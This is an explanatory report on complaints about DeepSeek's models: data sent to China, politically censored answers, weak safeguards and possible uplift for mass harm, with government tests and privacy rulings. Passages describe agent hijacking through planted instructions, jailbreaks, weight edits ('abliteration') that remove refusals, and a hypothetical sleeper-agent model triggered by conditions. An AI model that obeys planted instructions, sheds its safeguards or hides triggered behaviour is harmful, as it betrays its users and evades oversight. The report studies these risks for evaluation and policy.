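# Complaints about DeepSeek: data security, censorship and catastrophic risk

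## What is DeepSeek accused of?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write prose and software, as ChatGPT does. Critics complain that its service sends users' data to China, that its models repeat or protect the Chinese government's positions, that the models readily answer harmful requests, and that they could help someone cause mass harm. Several governments have also barred their employees from using DeepSeek on official devices. The four complaints differ in who is harmed, what would prove them and what could be done about them.

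### The company and its models

DeepSeek's chatbot app launched on 10 January 2025 and soon topped Apple's US App Store, according to *Testimony of Dr. Julia Stoyanovich* (2025), a statement by the New York University computer scientist to a US House subcommittee. That same month the company released R1, a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Stoyanovich said that R1 and V3, the model it was built on, performed about as well as the leading American models but took far less hardware and labour to build. The US government reacted within days. TIME reported that the National Security Council was looking into the security implications and that the US Navy had banned its members from using DeepSeek.

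DeepSeek released R1-0528, a revision of R1, in May 2025, V3.1 in August 2025 and V4 Pro in April 2026. V3.1 combined a "thinking" mode for complex tasks with a plainer mode for conversation, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek's hybrid reasoning model V3.1-Terminus delivers higher scores on tool-based agent tasks*. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, rated V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had examined by then. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with American models that were two months old. CAISI (2026), partly using unpublished tests, found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old.

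On 10 September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, a smaller model that the company says outperforms V4 Pro. An update, V4.1-Flash-1017, came out on 17 October. The state-run Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance* reports higher scores, which come from DeepSeek's own tests. The company is preparing to sell shares on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to NDTV Profit's *IPO-Bound DeepSeek Launches V4.1-Flash As Smallest Model In New AI Architecture*.

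The list of versions matters because much of the evidence against DeepSeek concerns R1 and V3.1, and those findings may not hold for V4.1-Flash.

### Hosted service and open weights

There are two ways to use a DeepSeek model, and they put different people in control. Most of what follows depends on this distinction, which has little to do with China.

DeepSeek's hosted service consists of its app, its website and its programming interface (API), which other companies' software uses to send requests. The models run on DeepSeek's servers, so DeepSeek receives whatever users type, chooses which model replies, and can filter both the users' text and the model's answers.

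DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, which people can run without a DeepSeek account or any connection to the company. Weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and in effect they are the model. DeepSeek releases them under the MIT licence, which lets anyone download, modify and run them, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model on one's own machines, lists the October update's weights as a download beside those of the September release.

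Running the full-size models requires powerful hardware. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Even if each took only half a byte, as in the compact format that the vLLM guide gives for the largest part of the model, they would take up about 276 gigabytes. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented data-centre chips. A hospital or a well-funded group can do the same, but the full-size model is too large for a laptop.

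Another company can also run the weights and sell access, as Microsoft does with DeepSeek models on its Azure cloud. Hartford's *The Demonization of DeepSeek* separates these three situations and points out that in this middle case privacy depends on the host, not on DeepSeek. Hartford is a partisan who makes "uncensored" models himself and wrote the essay as an attack on the US government's evaluation, but he is right on this point.

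The two forms also differ in how much control DeepSeek keeps after release. On 14 September 2026 the company began redirecting all API requests for V4 Pro to V4.1-Flash, so its API customers lost access to V4 Pro. Anyone who had already downloaded the model still has it. DeepSeek can also fix a fault in its hosted service quickly, but it cannot fix copies on other people's machines.

Some complaints blur the difference between a model's weights and the software that runs them. In August 2025, a group of US senators asked the Commerce Secretary for cases of Chinese open-source models "feeding" American data to the Chinese military (Senator Young's office, *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model*, 2025). A file of weights cannot send data to anyone, but an app or other software built around the weights can.

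### The four complaints

Stated precisely, the charges are these:

- The data complaint is that using DeepSeek exposes users' information to the company, to outsiders or to the Chinese state.
- The censorship complaint is that DeepSeek models refuse, omit or slant answers in line with Chinese Communist Party positions.
- The safeguard complaint is that DeepSeek models comply with harmful requests that other models refuse.
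- The uplift complaint is that a DeepSeek model gives a person real added ability to cause mass harm, beyond what a search engine or textbook gives.

Four complaints about DeepSeek were circulating within weeks of R1's release. TIME's article of January 2025 covered the storage of user data in China, R1's refusal to discuss the 1989 massacre at Tiananmen Square, and the worry that open models might help people make biological weapons. A little later, CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, added the charge of weak safeguards. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025) also alleges that DeepSeek built its model with stolen American technology, but that is a dispute over trade and intellectual property and would not make the product more dangerous to use even if it were true.

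| Complaint | Who is harmed | Hosted service only, or downloaded weights too? | Evidence that would prove it | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The user, and anyone whose information the user types in | Chiefly the hosted service; with downloaded weights, only through a hijacked or sabotaged agent | Privacy terms, captured network traffic, the law on state access, a documented case of access | Keeping sensitive work off the hosted service; enforcing data-protection law; running the weights in-house |
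| Censorship | Readers who take a slanted answer for a neutral one | Both; the hosted service can add filters of its own | The same political questions put to DeepSeek and to rival models, in several languages, with the app and the weights tested separately | Disclosure; another model for political subjects; retraining the weights |
| Safeguard | Victims of the person asking, such as the targets of fraud or hacking | Both; with downloaded weights the user can strip the safeguards out | The share of harmful test requests answered, beside rival models under equal conditions | Better refusal training and filters, which bind only those who use a hosted copy |
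| Uplift | The public at large | Both; nobody can recall the weights | Trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only ordinary sources; expert tests of dangerous skills | Testing before release; a decision on whether to publish the weights; control of dangerous materials |

The agents mentioned in the table's first row are models connected to tools, so that they can read mail, open files or run programs without a person approving each step. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads, and the agent then acts against its user, for example by sending out the user's private files. CAISI treats this as a growing risk for agents in general. The weakness is in the model itself, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. The stolen information goes to whoever planted the instructions, who may have no connection to China.

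### Three users

If a civil servant pastes a draft budget into the DeepSeek app and asks for a summary, the data complaint applies in full, because the text goes to DeepSeek. The company's privacy policy, as quoted by TIME in January 2025, allows it to collect IP addresses and keystroke patterns and to store personal information on servers in China. If the civil servant then asks for a briefing on Taiwan, the censorship complaint applies too. The other two complaints barely affect this user, who wants nothing harmful. Banning the app on government devices deals with most of the problem.

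If a hospital downloads the weights and runs the model on its own server to summarise patients' records, DeepSeek receives no data. Any slant from training remains in the weights, though it will seldom show in a discharge letter. The complaint about safeguards begins to matter if the hospital opens the model to the public as a chatbot, since a visitor might coax harmful answers out of it. For that case, Hartford sensibly advises putting a second model in front to screen both the questions and the answers.

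The hospital faces more risk if it turns the model into an agent that reads incoming mail, because a hijacked agent could send records out. In testimony to the House science committee, Fist also raised the possibility of a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves normally until some condition holds, such as a certain date or signs that it is running inside an American organisation. He cited an experiment by the American developer Anthropic showing that training can produce such a model. The experiment is not evidence that DeepSeek has made one, but the hospital has no simple way to rule it out.

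The third user means harm. He downloads the weights, retrains the model until it no longer refuses anything, and asks for help with a weapon or an attack. The data and censorship complaints don't apply to him, and running the model privately helps him because no company can see what he asks. A ban on government devices doesn't affect him either. The safeguard complaint applies only in part, because strong safeguards would have made more work for him but would not have stopped him. The uplift complaint matters far more in his case, because it concerns whether the altered model can give him information he could not have found elsewhere.

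### Capability and safeguards

The third user shows why a model's capability and its safeguards need to be measured separately. Capability is the hardest work a model can do when nothing makes it refuse, and safeguards are the training and filters meant to make it refuse.

A model's ability and its safety come largely from different stages of development. Stoyanovich describes three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a body of text, which for V3 contained 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning on narrower material then improves it at particular tasks, such as mathematics or code. Finally, alignment steers its answers towards what people find acceptable and safe, often by having reviewers rank several answers to the same question. She says DeepSeek did less alignment with V3, relying on example answers and automated filtering instead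 of large-scale human ranking. A developer can therefore do less in the last stage and still have a very capable model.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a model from another Chinese developer, distinguishes model-level safeguards, which training builds into the weights, from system-level safeguards, such as separate filters that the operator runs around the model. A person who downloads the weights gets only the model-level safeguards and can remove even those. CAISI mentions one method, "abliteration", which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests.

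A common kind of test uses jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers when the tester uses a jailbreak. CAISI regards such results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, because they don't account for any changes users could make to the weights.

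A high attack success rate does not establish uplift either. CAISI notes that its test of sensitive biological questions measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A model that gives a detailed but wrong procedure would therefore score as badly as one whose procedure works. Assessing whether DeepSeek could help cause a catastrophe also requires checking whether its answers are correct and whether they add anything to published sources.

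### How CAISI tested DeepSeek in 2025

One government study comes up throughout the dispute, and its design affects how widely its results apply. It was conducted by CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the results on 30 September 2025. (Parts of CAISI's website now use the abbreviation CAISSI.) According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the study was done under President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models.

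CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, including some public ones and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance, and CAISI also used those to compare costs. The study also covered jailbreaks, agent hijacking, the repetition of Chinese Communist Party narratives, and how widely people had adopted the models. It therefore directly tested the complaints about censorship and safeguards, but NIST listed no test of uplift, meaning whether the models help people do anything dangerous.

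According to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025), CAISI ran the weights itself instead of querying the developer's service. This can be true only of models with published weights. CAISI gives a more precise account in its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, where it says it accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud APIs and downloaded the Chinese models to run on its own cloud servers. It warns that testing the developers' own APIs might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. The 2025 study therefore cannot establish what DeepSeek's app does with a user's data, or how the app answers after DeepSeek's own filters are applied.

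The comparison may also be unfair. In the 2026 safeguard tests, CAISI left the American companies' filters on and added none to the Chinese models, to match what a person who downloads them would get. If it did the same in 2025, it was comparing filtered American products with unfiltered Chinese models. That is reasonable for a business choosing between the two, but it is a poor way to judge how carefully each company trains its models. Among the American models, gpt-oss is an exception because OpenAI publishes its weights. Hartford complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models. This overlooks gpt-oss, though a single American open model is a thin basis for comparison. He also objects to the private benchmarks because outsiders cannot repeat them, but keeping tasks unpublished makes it less likely that a model has seen them in training. In its test of V4 Pro, CAISI called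 two such benchmarks "uncontaminated", though it added that a few outside parties may have seen the tasks in one of them.

The three DeepSeek models in the study are now more than a year old. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. Its safeguard tests of V4 are in the GLM-5.2 assessment, which included the DeepSeek model for comparison.

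## Does using DeepSeek send data to China?

Using DeepSeek's app, website or API sends data to China, and the company says so in its privacy policy. It is less clear who else receives the data and whether the Chinese state has ever asked for it. The answer is different when someone other than DeepSeek runs the model.

### What the privacy policy says

In a policy dated 15 May 2024, eight months before R1 came out, DeepSeek (2024) told users that it kept their information on servers in China. By R1's release, the policy listed dates of birth, email addresses, phone numbers, passwords, keystrokes and anything users typed or uploaded among the data DeepSeek collected, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*. In *DeepSeek* (2025), written to advise companies, the law firm Ropes & Gray notes that the terms also let DeepSeek train its models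 on the data, share it with advertising and analytics partners, and pass it on if the company is sold.

The policy's mention of keystrokes caused particular alarm, but it may have been a drafting error. DeepSeek told South Korea's privacy regulator that it had written the passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered keystroke data, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026), a survey of the regulators' cases. This is the company's own account, but it did then revise the policy.

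On 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) added a section for European users to its privacy policy, giving a legal basis for each use of their data. The current policy, which DeepSeek (2026) last updated on 10 February 2026, is more explicit about location: "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data in People's Republic of China." DeepSeek keeps what users type for as long as they have an account, and other companies in its group may use it to train models. It asks users not to enter sensitive information, such as health details. DeepSeek may also share data with law enforcement and "public authorities" when it believes in good faith that this is necessary, and the policy does not limit this to the authorities of any one country.

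In *DeepSeek and the China data question*, Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, writes that DeepSeek's December 2024 policy did not say where it stored data. This looks like a mistake, since the May 2024 policy did say where, and BGR quoted the same sentence from the policy around the time of R1's release. Christakis also quotes a newer provision that gives European users the right to keep their data out of training, though he doubts that regulators can check whether DeepSeek honours it.

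DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover people who use another company's product built on DeepSeek's API, and it leaves that company to inform them. These people can send text to DeepSeek without opening a DeepSeek account.

### What Chinese law allows

Storage in China matters mainly because the Chinese state can require companies there to help its police and intelligence services. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since the same year, requires companies that run networks to give technical help to the police and state security bodies. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when those bodies need data to protect national security or investigate crime. The authorities must first go through an approval procedure, but it is internal to the state.

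Meike Kamp, the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, took a similar view in *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025). She said that Chinese authorities have "extensive access rights" to data held by Chinese companies, and that DeepSeek's users have no enforceable rights or effective legal remedies in China.

None of the investigations described below documented a Chinese agency obtaining a DeepSeek user's data. China's Foreign Ministry denied ever asking companies to collect data illegally, according to a Reuters report carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea data protection authority finds DeepSeek breached data privacy rules*. That denial doesn't rule out demands under the three laws above, which would be legal in China. The lack of a known case is also weak evidence that none exists,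 since neither an intelligence service nor the company it approached would be likely to announce it. The legal power is reason enough for a civil servant not to paste in a draft budget, but it is not enough to support the claim that DeepSeek passes its users' conversations to the Communist Party.

### What investigators found

Four technical findings come up again and again in the case against DeepSeek, and they differ a good deal in strength.

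In January 2025, researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz examined about 30 publicly accessible DeepSeek web addresses and found that two led to a database that required no password. One of its tables held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January, with chat histories and secret API keys in plain text. An intruder could have taken full control of the database and, depending on its settings, might also have copied passwords and files from the server. Wiz says that it only listed what was there, and that DeepSeek fixed the problem promptly once told. Nobody has established whether someone else found the database first. The exposure is strong evidence that DeepSeek was careless with users' chats, but it gave the Chinese state no special access to them.

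NowSecure (2025), which sells security testing for mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real phones in early February and inspected its traffic. The developers had switched off App Transport Security, the iOS protection that stops apps from sending sensitive data unencrypted. When a user first opened the app, it sent registration data and device details unencrypted, so anyone able to watch the network could read or alter them. The app also encrypted a user ID with an obsolete method, and the key was written into the app, where an expert could extract it. It also left sensitive data in a cache on the phone, where someone holding the unlocked phone might recover it.

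NowSecure warns in its summary that these faults could expose users' prompts, but the traffic it published doesn't support that. The unencrypted requests it reproduces contain device and registration data, while the addresses it lists for chats use encrypted connections. The underlying flaw does seem to be real, since IT staff at Canada's University of Waterloo said in *DeepSeek app security and privacy weaknesses* (2025) that they had confirmed the missing network protection. Whether later versions of the app fixed these faults is unconfirmed.

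NowSecure also saw the app sending data to Volcengine, a cloud service owned by ByteDance, the Chinese parent company of TikTok. One Volcengine address led to a server in the United States, on an American telecoms company's network. NowSecure points out that a server's location does not reveal where its owner later sends the data. Network traffic to a US server therefore cannot show that the data reached China.

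Critics have exaggerated the third finding the most. Feroot Security, a Canadian company, deciphered deliberately obscured code on the login page of DeepSeek's website and found links to systems belonging to China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company. In 2019, US regulators had refused China Mobile permission to operate in the United States. In *Feroot Research Uncovers DeepSeek’s Connection to Chinese State-Owned Telecom*, Feroot's chief executive, Tsarynny, wrote that the code "could potentially" send login information to China Mobile.

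The Associated Press asked two academics, Joel Reardon and Serge Egelman, to check, and both confirmed that the links were there (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Neither they nor Feroot saw any data go to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, and they did not test the mobile app. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or login methods. The links pointed to China Mobile's identity verification systems, which would fit a service that lets Chinese customers sign in with their phone numbers, but DeepSeek did not answer the AP's questions.

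Two months later, the House Select Committee on the CCP presented this possibility as fact. It reported that DeepSeek channels American users' data directly to the Communist Party through systems connected to China Mobile, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The tests reported by the AP do not support that claim, because they concerned only login data and a telecoms company, and nobody observed a transfer even to that company.

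The South Korean finding is the strongest of the four, because a regulator made it and DeepSeek admitted the central fact. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) found that DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States between 15 January and 15 February 2025, without asking users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the Chinese companies was Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate behind Volcengine. It received what users typed into the chatbot and information about their devices and networks.

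DeepSeek said that it used Volcano's cloud services to improve security and the user experience, and that Volcano operated separately from ByteDance. The PIPC replied that none of this required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

Radio Free Asia reports the commission's estimate that the transfers affected about 1.5 million users of a service with about 50,000 users a day. That estimate equals 50,000 users a day multiplied by 30 days. If the commission calculated it this way, it counted a daily user 30 times, and the real number of people was lower. The case proves that DeepSeek gave private conversations to another Chinese company without permission, but not that the company passed them to the state.

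### How the privacy cases ended

Governments also restricted DeepSeek on national-security grounds, mostly by barring it from official devices. Privacy regulators in Italy, South Korea and Germany brought their cases under data protection law, and none used what the model might say or help someone do as a legal ground.

Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 what data it collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to European law. The Garante found that people in Italy could still use the website and that those who had already registered could still use the service. On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

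The Garante based its order on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It objected that DeepSeek's policy existed only in English, did not explain the legal basis for each use of data, and left people unable to exercise their rights. It also held that storing the data in China breached Article 32, which requires companies to keep personal data secure. The order was still in force a year later, according to Christakis. In May 2025 DeepSeek appointed a representative in the EU, as the GDPR requires of foreign companies serving Europeans, but only after the Greek regulator pressed it to.

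**South Korea.** The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) relied on the country's Personal Information Protection Act. It wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, and on 15 February the company suspended new downloads from Korean app stores at the regulator's request. Existing users kept their access. Over the next two months, DeepSeek published a Korean-language privacy policy, let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, and introduced age checks. It had previously barred children under 14 but had not checked users' ages.

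On 24 April the PIPC published its findings and told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano. Downloads resumed four days later. Christakis and Raj write that DeepSeek accepted the PIPC's recommendations, but Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes the acceptance as partial. Once accepted, the recommendations had the force of a binding order, and the PIPC planned inspections at least twice a year. The PIPC evidently regards the case as a success, since it presented its findings again in November 2025 at a competition for good administrative practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek*.

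The PIPC has taken similar action against a Korean company. *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, describes how the regulator ruled that Kakao Pay, a payments company, had illegally sent data to China. The PIPC used the breach to justify ordering the deletion of a model, a harsher penalty than DeepSeek received. Christakis suspects that this enforcement record explains why DeepSeek cooperated in Seoul but not in Rome.

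**Germany.** On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its apps from German app stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act required the companies to review the report but not to remove the app, and both declined to remove it from their German stores.

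The German action was based on Article 46(1) of the GDPR, which requires a company to provide its own safeguards when it transfers personal data out of the EU to a country whose protections the EU has not recognised as adequate. China has no such recognition, and the commissioner said DeepSeek had offered no convincing evidence of equivalent protection.

Christakis thinks she chose the wrong article of the GDPR. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, a "transfer" requires one organisation to pass data to another. A person in Germany who types into the app gives data directly to a Chinese company, so on his reading there is no transfer and Article 46 does not apply. DeepSeek must still follow the GDPR's rules on legal basis, openness and security. He seems right about direct collection, but his argument is less clearly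 right about data that DeepSeek then hands to another company, as it did with Volcano. The commissioner's statement does mention transfers to "Chinese data processors". The dispute is over which rule DeepSeek broke, and Christakis does not suggest that it complied with the law.

### Do American chatbots collect less?

Tech.co's *Is DeepSeek Safe?* concludes that OpenAI and DeepSeek collect similar data and that the main difference is where it goes. NowSecure concedes that many apps collect the kinds of device details it found in DeepSeek's. A civil servant in Rome who pastes a draft budget into ChatGPT also sends it to a foreign company, and American companies must hand over data when a court orders it.

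Italy's regulator had already acted against ChatGPT on similar grounds. In March 2023 the Garante blocked ChatGPT because OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no valid legal basis for training on personal data, and lacked proper age checks. The Garante lifted the block within weeks, once OpenAI had rewritten its notices and given users a way to refuse training. It later fined OpenAI €15 million, which the company appealed. The Garante therefore applied the same law to an American company and a Chinese one, though DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, responded at first by denying that the law covered it.

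Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reports that the South Korean regulator's objections were also partly about consent and openness. DeepSeek could correct those failings, and it largely did in South Korea. Moving users' data out of reach of Chinese law would be a much bigger change. Christakis writes that by early 2026 DeepSeek had not given Europeans the option to store their data outside China, or explained what access the Chinese authorities might have.

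### What changes on someone else's server

All the findings above concern DeepSeek's hosted service. If a hospital runs the weights itself or uses Microsoft's copy, DeepSeek holds no patient records that the Chinese authorities could demand. NowSecure recommended both arrangements as alternatives to the app.

What remains is the worry that the download contains something harmful. This could take two forms, and they need different checks.

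The first is ordinary malicious code. A model download often includes small programs alongside the weights, and the user's computer may run them when it loads the model. HiddenLayer, a security company whose work Christakis cites, noted that DeepSeek's official model required users to turn on a setting that lets such code run. That makes an attack possible, but it isn't evidence that one took place. Protect AI, another security company, found no vulnerabilities in the official R1 files on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. It did find altered versions, uploaded by other people, that could run any code their makers chose when someone loaded them. The site has more than a thousand R1 derivatives, so the practical danger is downloading a stranger's copy by mistake. Protect AI's result applies only to R1, so anyone installing V4.1-Flash would need to have its files checked separately.

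The second form is hidden behaviour in the weights themselves, such as the "sleeper agent" that Fist described to Congress. A scan for malicious code would not detect it, because the behaviour would come from the values training gave the weights rather than from any code. Protect AI's result is therefore reassuring about malware but is little evidence against sleeper agents. Ordinary testing could also miss a sleeper agent unless a tester happened to produce its trigger.

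An organisation can still limit the damage by running the model on a server with no outgoing connections, where it cannot send patients' records anywhere, whatever its training. That protection ends once the organisation connects the model to email or the internet as an agent. Even on an isolated server, a model could write faulty software or leave out an inconvenient fact, and NowSecure warned companies considering self-hosting that any censorship trained into the model would come with it.

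## Does DeepSeek censor its answers for the Chinese government?

Yes, DeepSeek's models censor their answers on subjects the Chinese government treats as sensitive. They refuse questions about Chinese politics, or answer them with official talking points, more often than American models do. Chinese law requires this kind of censorship from chatbots offered to the public in China. How much censorship a user sees depends on the subject, the language of the question and who is running the model.

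### The filter and the weights

DeepSeek can censor an answer with a filter on its hosted service, or by training the model to refuse certain questions or give the Chinese government's official version. Only the trained behaviour comes with the downloaded weights.

*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) documents the block on the service. The study tested R1 on 646 politically sensitive topics, all but two in Chinese, through DeepSeek's API in February and March 2025. Each request asked the model to comment on "this social issue in China". Sometimes the API returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". Outright refusals were rare, however, and more often the final answer left something out.

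*R1dacted* (2025) reports that R1 censors its answers even when it runs on other people's machines. On censored questions, R1 skipped its usual written reasoning and gave either a stock statement praising China or a short refusal. *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse* (2025) describes the same stock nationalistic replies and gives R1 the highest bias score of six models. Of the three DeepSeek models in that comparison, only R1 stood out clearly. The other two scored 0.262 and 0.246, barely above Anthropic's Claude Opus at 0.238.

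Hartford finds none of this surprising, because a model trained on Chinese data will reflect Chinese perspectives. That may explain some of the slant, but when a reasoning model skips its reasoning and gives a stock reply on Chinese politics, it looks much more like the result of deliberate training.

Researchers have also looked for the behaviour inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies one feature, roughly a recurring pattern of internal activity, in R1 and another in Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers link both features to alignment with the Chinese government. To test what the features do, they strengthened and weakened them while the models answered 30 neutrally worded questions on subjects such as Tibet and Hong Kong.

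*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far each model's answers to 100 China-sensitive questions departed from those of a group of mostly Western models. R1 departed from them in all ten categories of question, but the copy that Amazon Web Services hosts did not. This is unexpected, because if the censorship is in the weights, Amazon's copy should have it too. Amazon may have set up its copy to always reason first, which would prevent both kinds of reply that *R1dacted* describes, but this is a guess. A company that runs R1 outside DeepSeek's servers may therefore see less censorship, but it would have to test its own copy to find out.

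### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, they require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that might undermine national unity or state security. The Washington Times (2025) calls "core socialist values" a euphemism for supporting the ruling party's narratives. Companies must also register a service before launching it, and 611 services had registered by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*, an analysis by the Central European think tank CEIAS.

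The Measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't require a hospital in Lyon to use a censored model. But if a company trains one model for every market, users abroad also get the effects of whatever training it did for the Chinese regulator, and the company has little commercial reason to make a second version.

The Party expects more than refusals to answer. *Guided Intelligence*, from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, describes an official policy called *yulun daoxiang*, or guidance of public opinion, under which the authorities shape what people read as well as removing material. The China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) gives the example of the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake, in which thousands of children died in badly built schools. The authorities told Chinese media to stress solidarity in an unavoidable natural disaster and suppressed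 talk of a "man-made disaster". Asked in Chinese how many children had died in those schools, R1 answered along the lines of the official guidance. A test that counts only refusals would miss this kind of reply.

### CAISI's "four times as many"

In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI tried to measure this kind of slant by asking the models 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations, in English and in Chinese, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a later study of another Chinese model, defines the resulting "CCP alignment score" as the average percentage of Party talking points that a model agrees with when it answers a question. If CAISI listed four talking points for a question and the answer agreed with one, the score for that question would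 be 25%.

NIST announced that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Party narratives as the American ones. TechRepublic gives the percentages behind the comparison for V3.1:

| | V3.1 | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 5% | 2–3% |
| Questions in Chinese | 12% | 2–3% |

In Chinese, V3.1 agreed with 12% of the talking points, about four times the American rate. In English, the language most of the announcement's readers would use, it agreed with roughly 5%, about double the American rate. "Four times as many" fairly describes a real difference, but without the percentages a reader could easily imagine that the model recites propaganda in most of its answers.

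Press reports also changed the unit of NIST's figures. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reported four times as many misleading "responses", and TechRepublic presents its percentages as shares of responses. NIST defines the figures as shares of talking points, and one response can contain several talking points or none.

V3.1's results may also understate how censored DeepSeek's models are. CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. On a larger set of questions in late 2025, R1-0528 agreed with about 26% of the talking points in Chinese. NIST warns against comparing that figure directly with the earlier ones because the questions changed.

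Another weakness of the score is that it counts agreement, so a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen may do well on it. Hartford also objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. He is right that this makes the test one-sided, and an agency comparing models for political slant in general would have to test for American bias too, but doing so wouldn't change what the test found about DeepSeek. OECD's *US AI Models Exhibit Censorship and Bias on Authoritarian Topics* (2026) describes research in which American models often refused to criticise Xi Jinping but readily criticised democratic leaders. This is some evidence of a related fault in American models, but the entry is an AI-generated summary on an incident-monitoring site, so it deserves less weight than the study itself would.

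### How often the models refuse

The percentages are much higher in studies that count refusals on deliberately sensitive questions. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 political questions. Four of the models were Chinese, including one from DeepSeek. The questions came from events that Chinese censors had scrubbed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. According to CEIAS's summary, the Chinese models refused between 30 and 60% of the time and the Western ones at most 3%. When the Chinese models answered, they sometimes disputed the question's premise, left out key facts or made them up.

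The gap was smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests censorship rather than a general tendency not to answer. But Pan and Xu wrote their questions in June 2023 and compared the Chinese models with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, among others, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of models.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) reports that DeepSeek refused 90.3% of English-language requests about China and 11.1% of those about foreign countries. This was the widest gap between the two rates among the four Chinese models in the study. ByteDance's Doubao refused more of the requests about China (98.6%), but it also refused 61.1% of those about foreign countries. These figures don't separate a model's own refusals from blocks by the service around it.

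*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested whether models, including DeepSeek's V4, will help with information operations, which are organised attempts to manipulate public opinion. V4 Flash, a smaller version of V4 Pro, complied with 96% of requests based on benign claims but only 18% of those based on claims critical of China. V4 Pro's compliance was 55 percentage points lower for claims critical of China than for benign ones. More than half of the 19 models showed a drop of less than 10 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 complied more often when the claims were critical of China. The paper discusses filtering by the provider as a possible cause, so V4's downloaded weights may be less restrictive than these results suggest. CAISI's 2026 reports, an evaluation of V4 Pro and later safeguard tests, did not measure Party narratives.

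The Taipei Times (2025) reported that the House Select Committee on the CCP found DeepSeek alters or suppresses "up to 85 percent" of responses to suit the Party. That figure is believable for a list of questions chosen because Beijing dislikes them, but it can't be true of DeepSeek's answers as a whole, most of which concern things like spreadsheets and homework.

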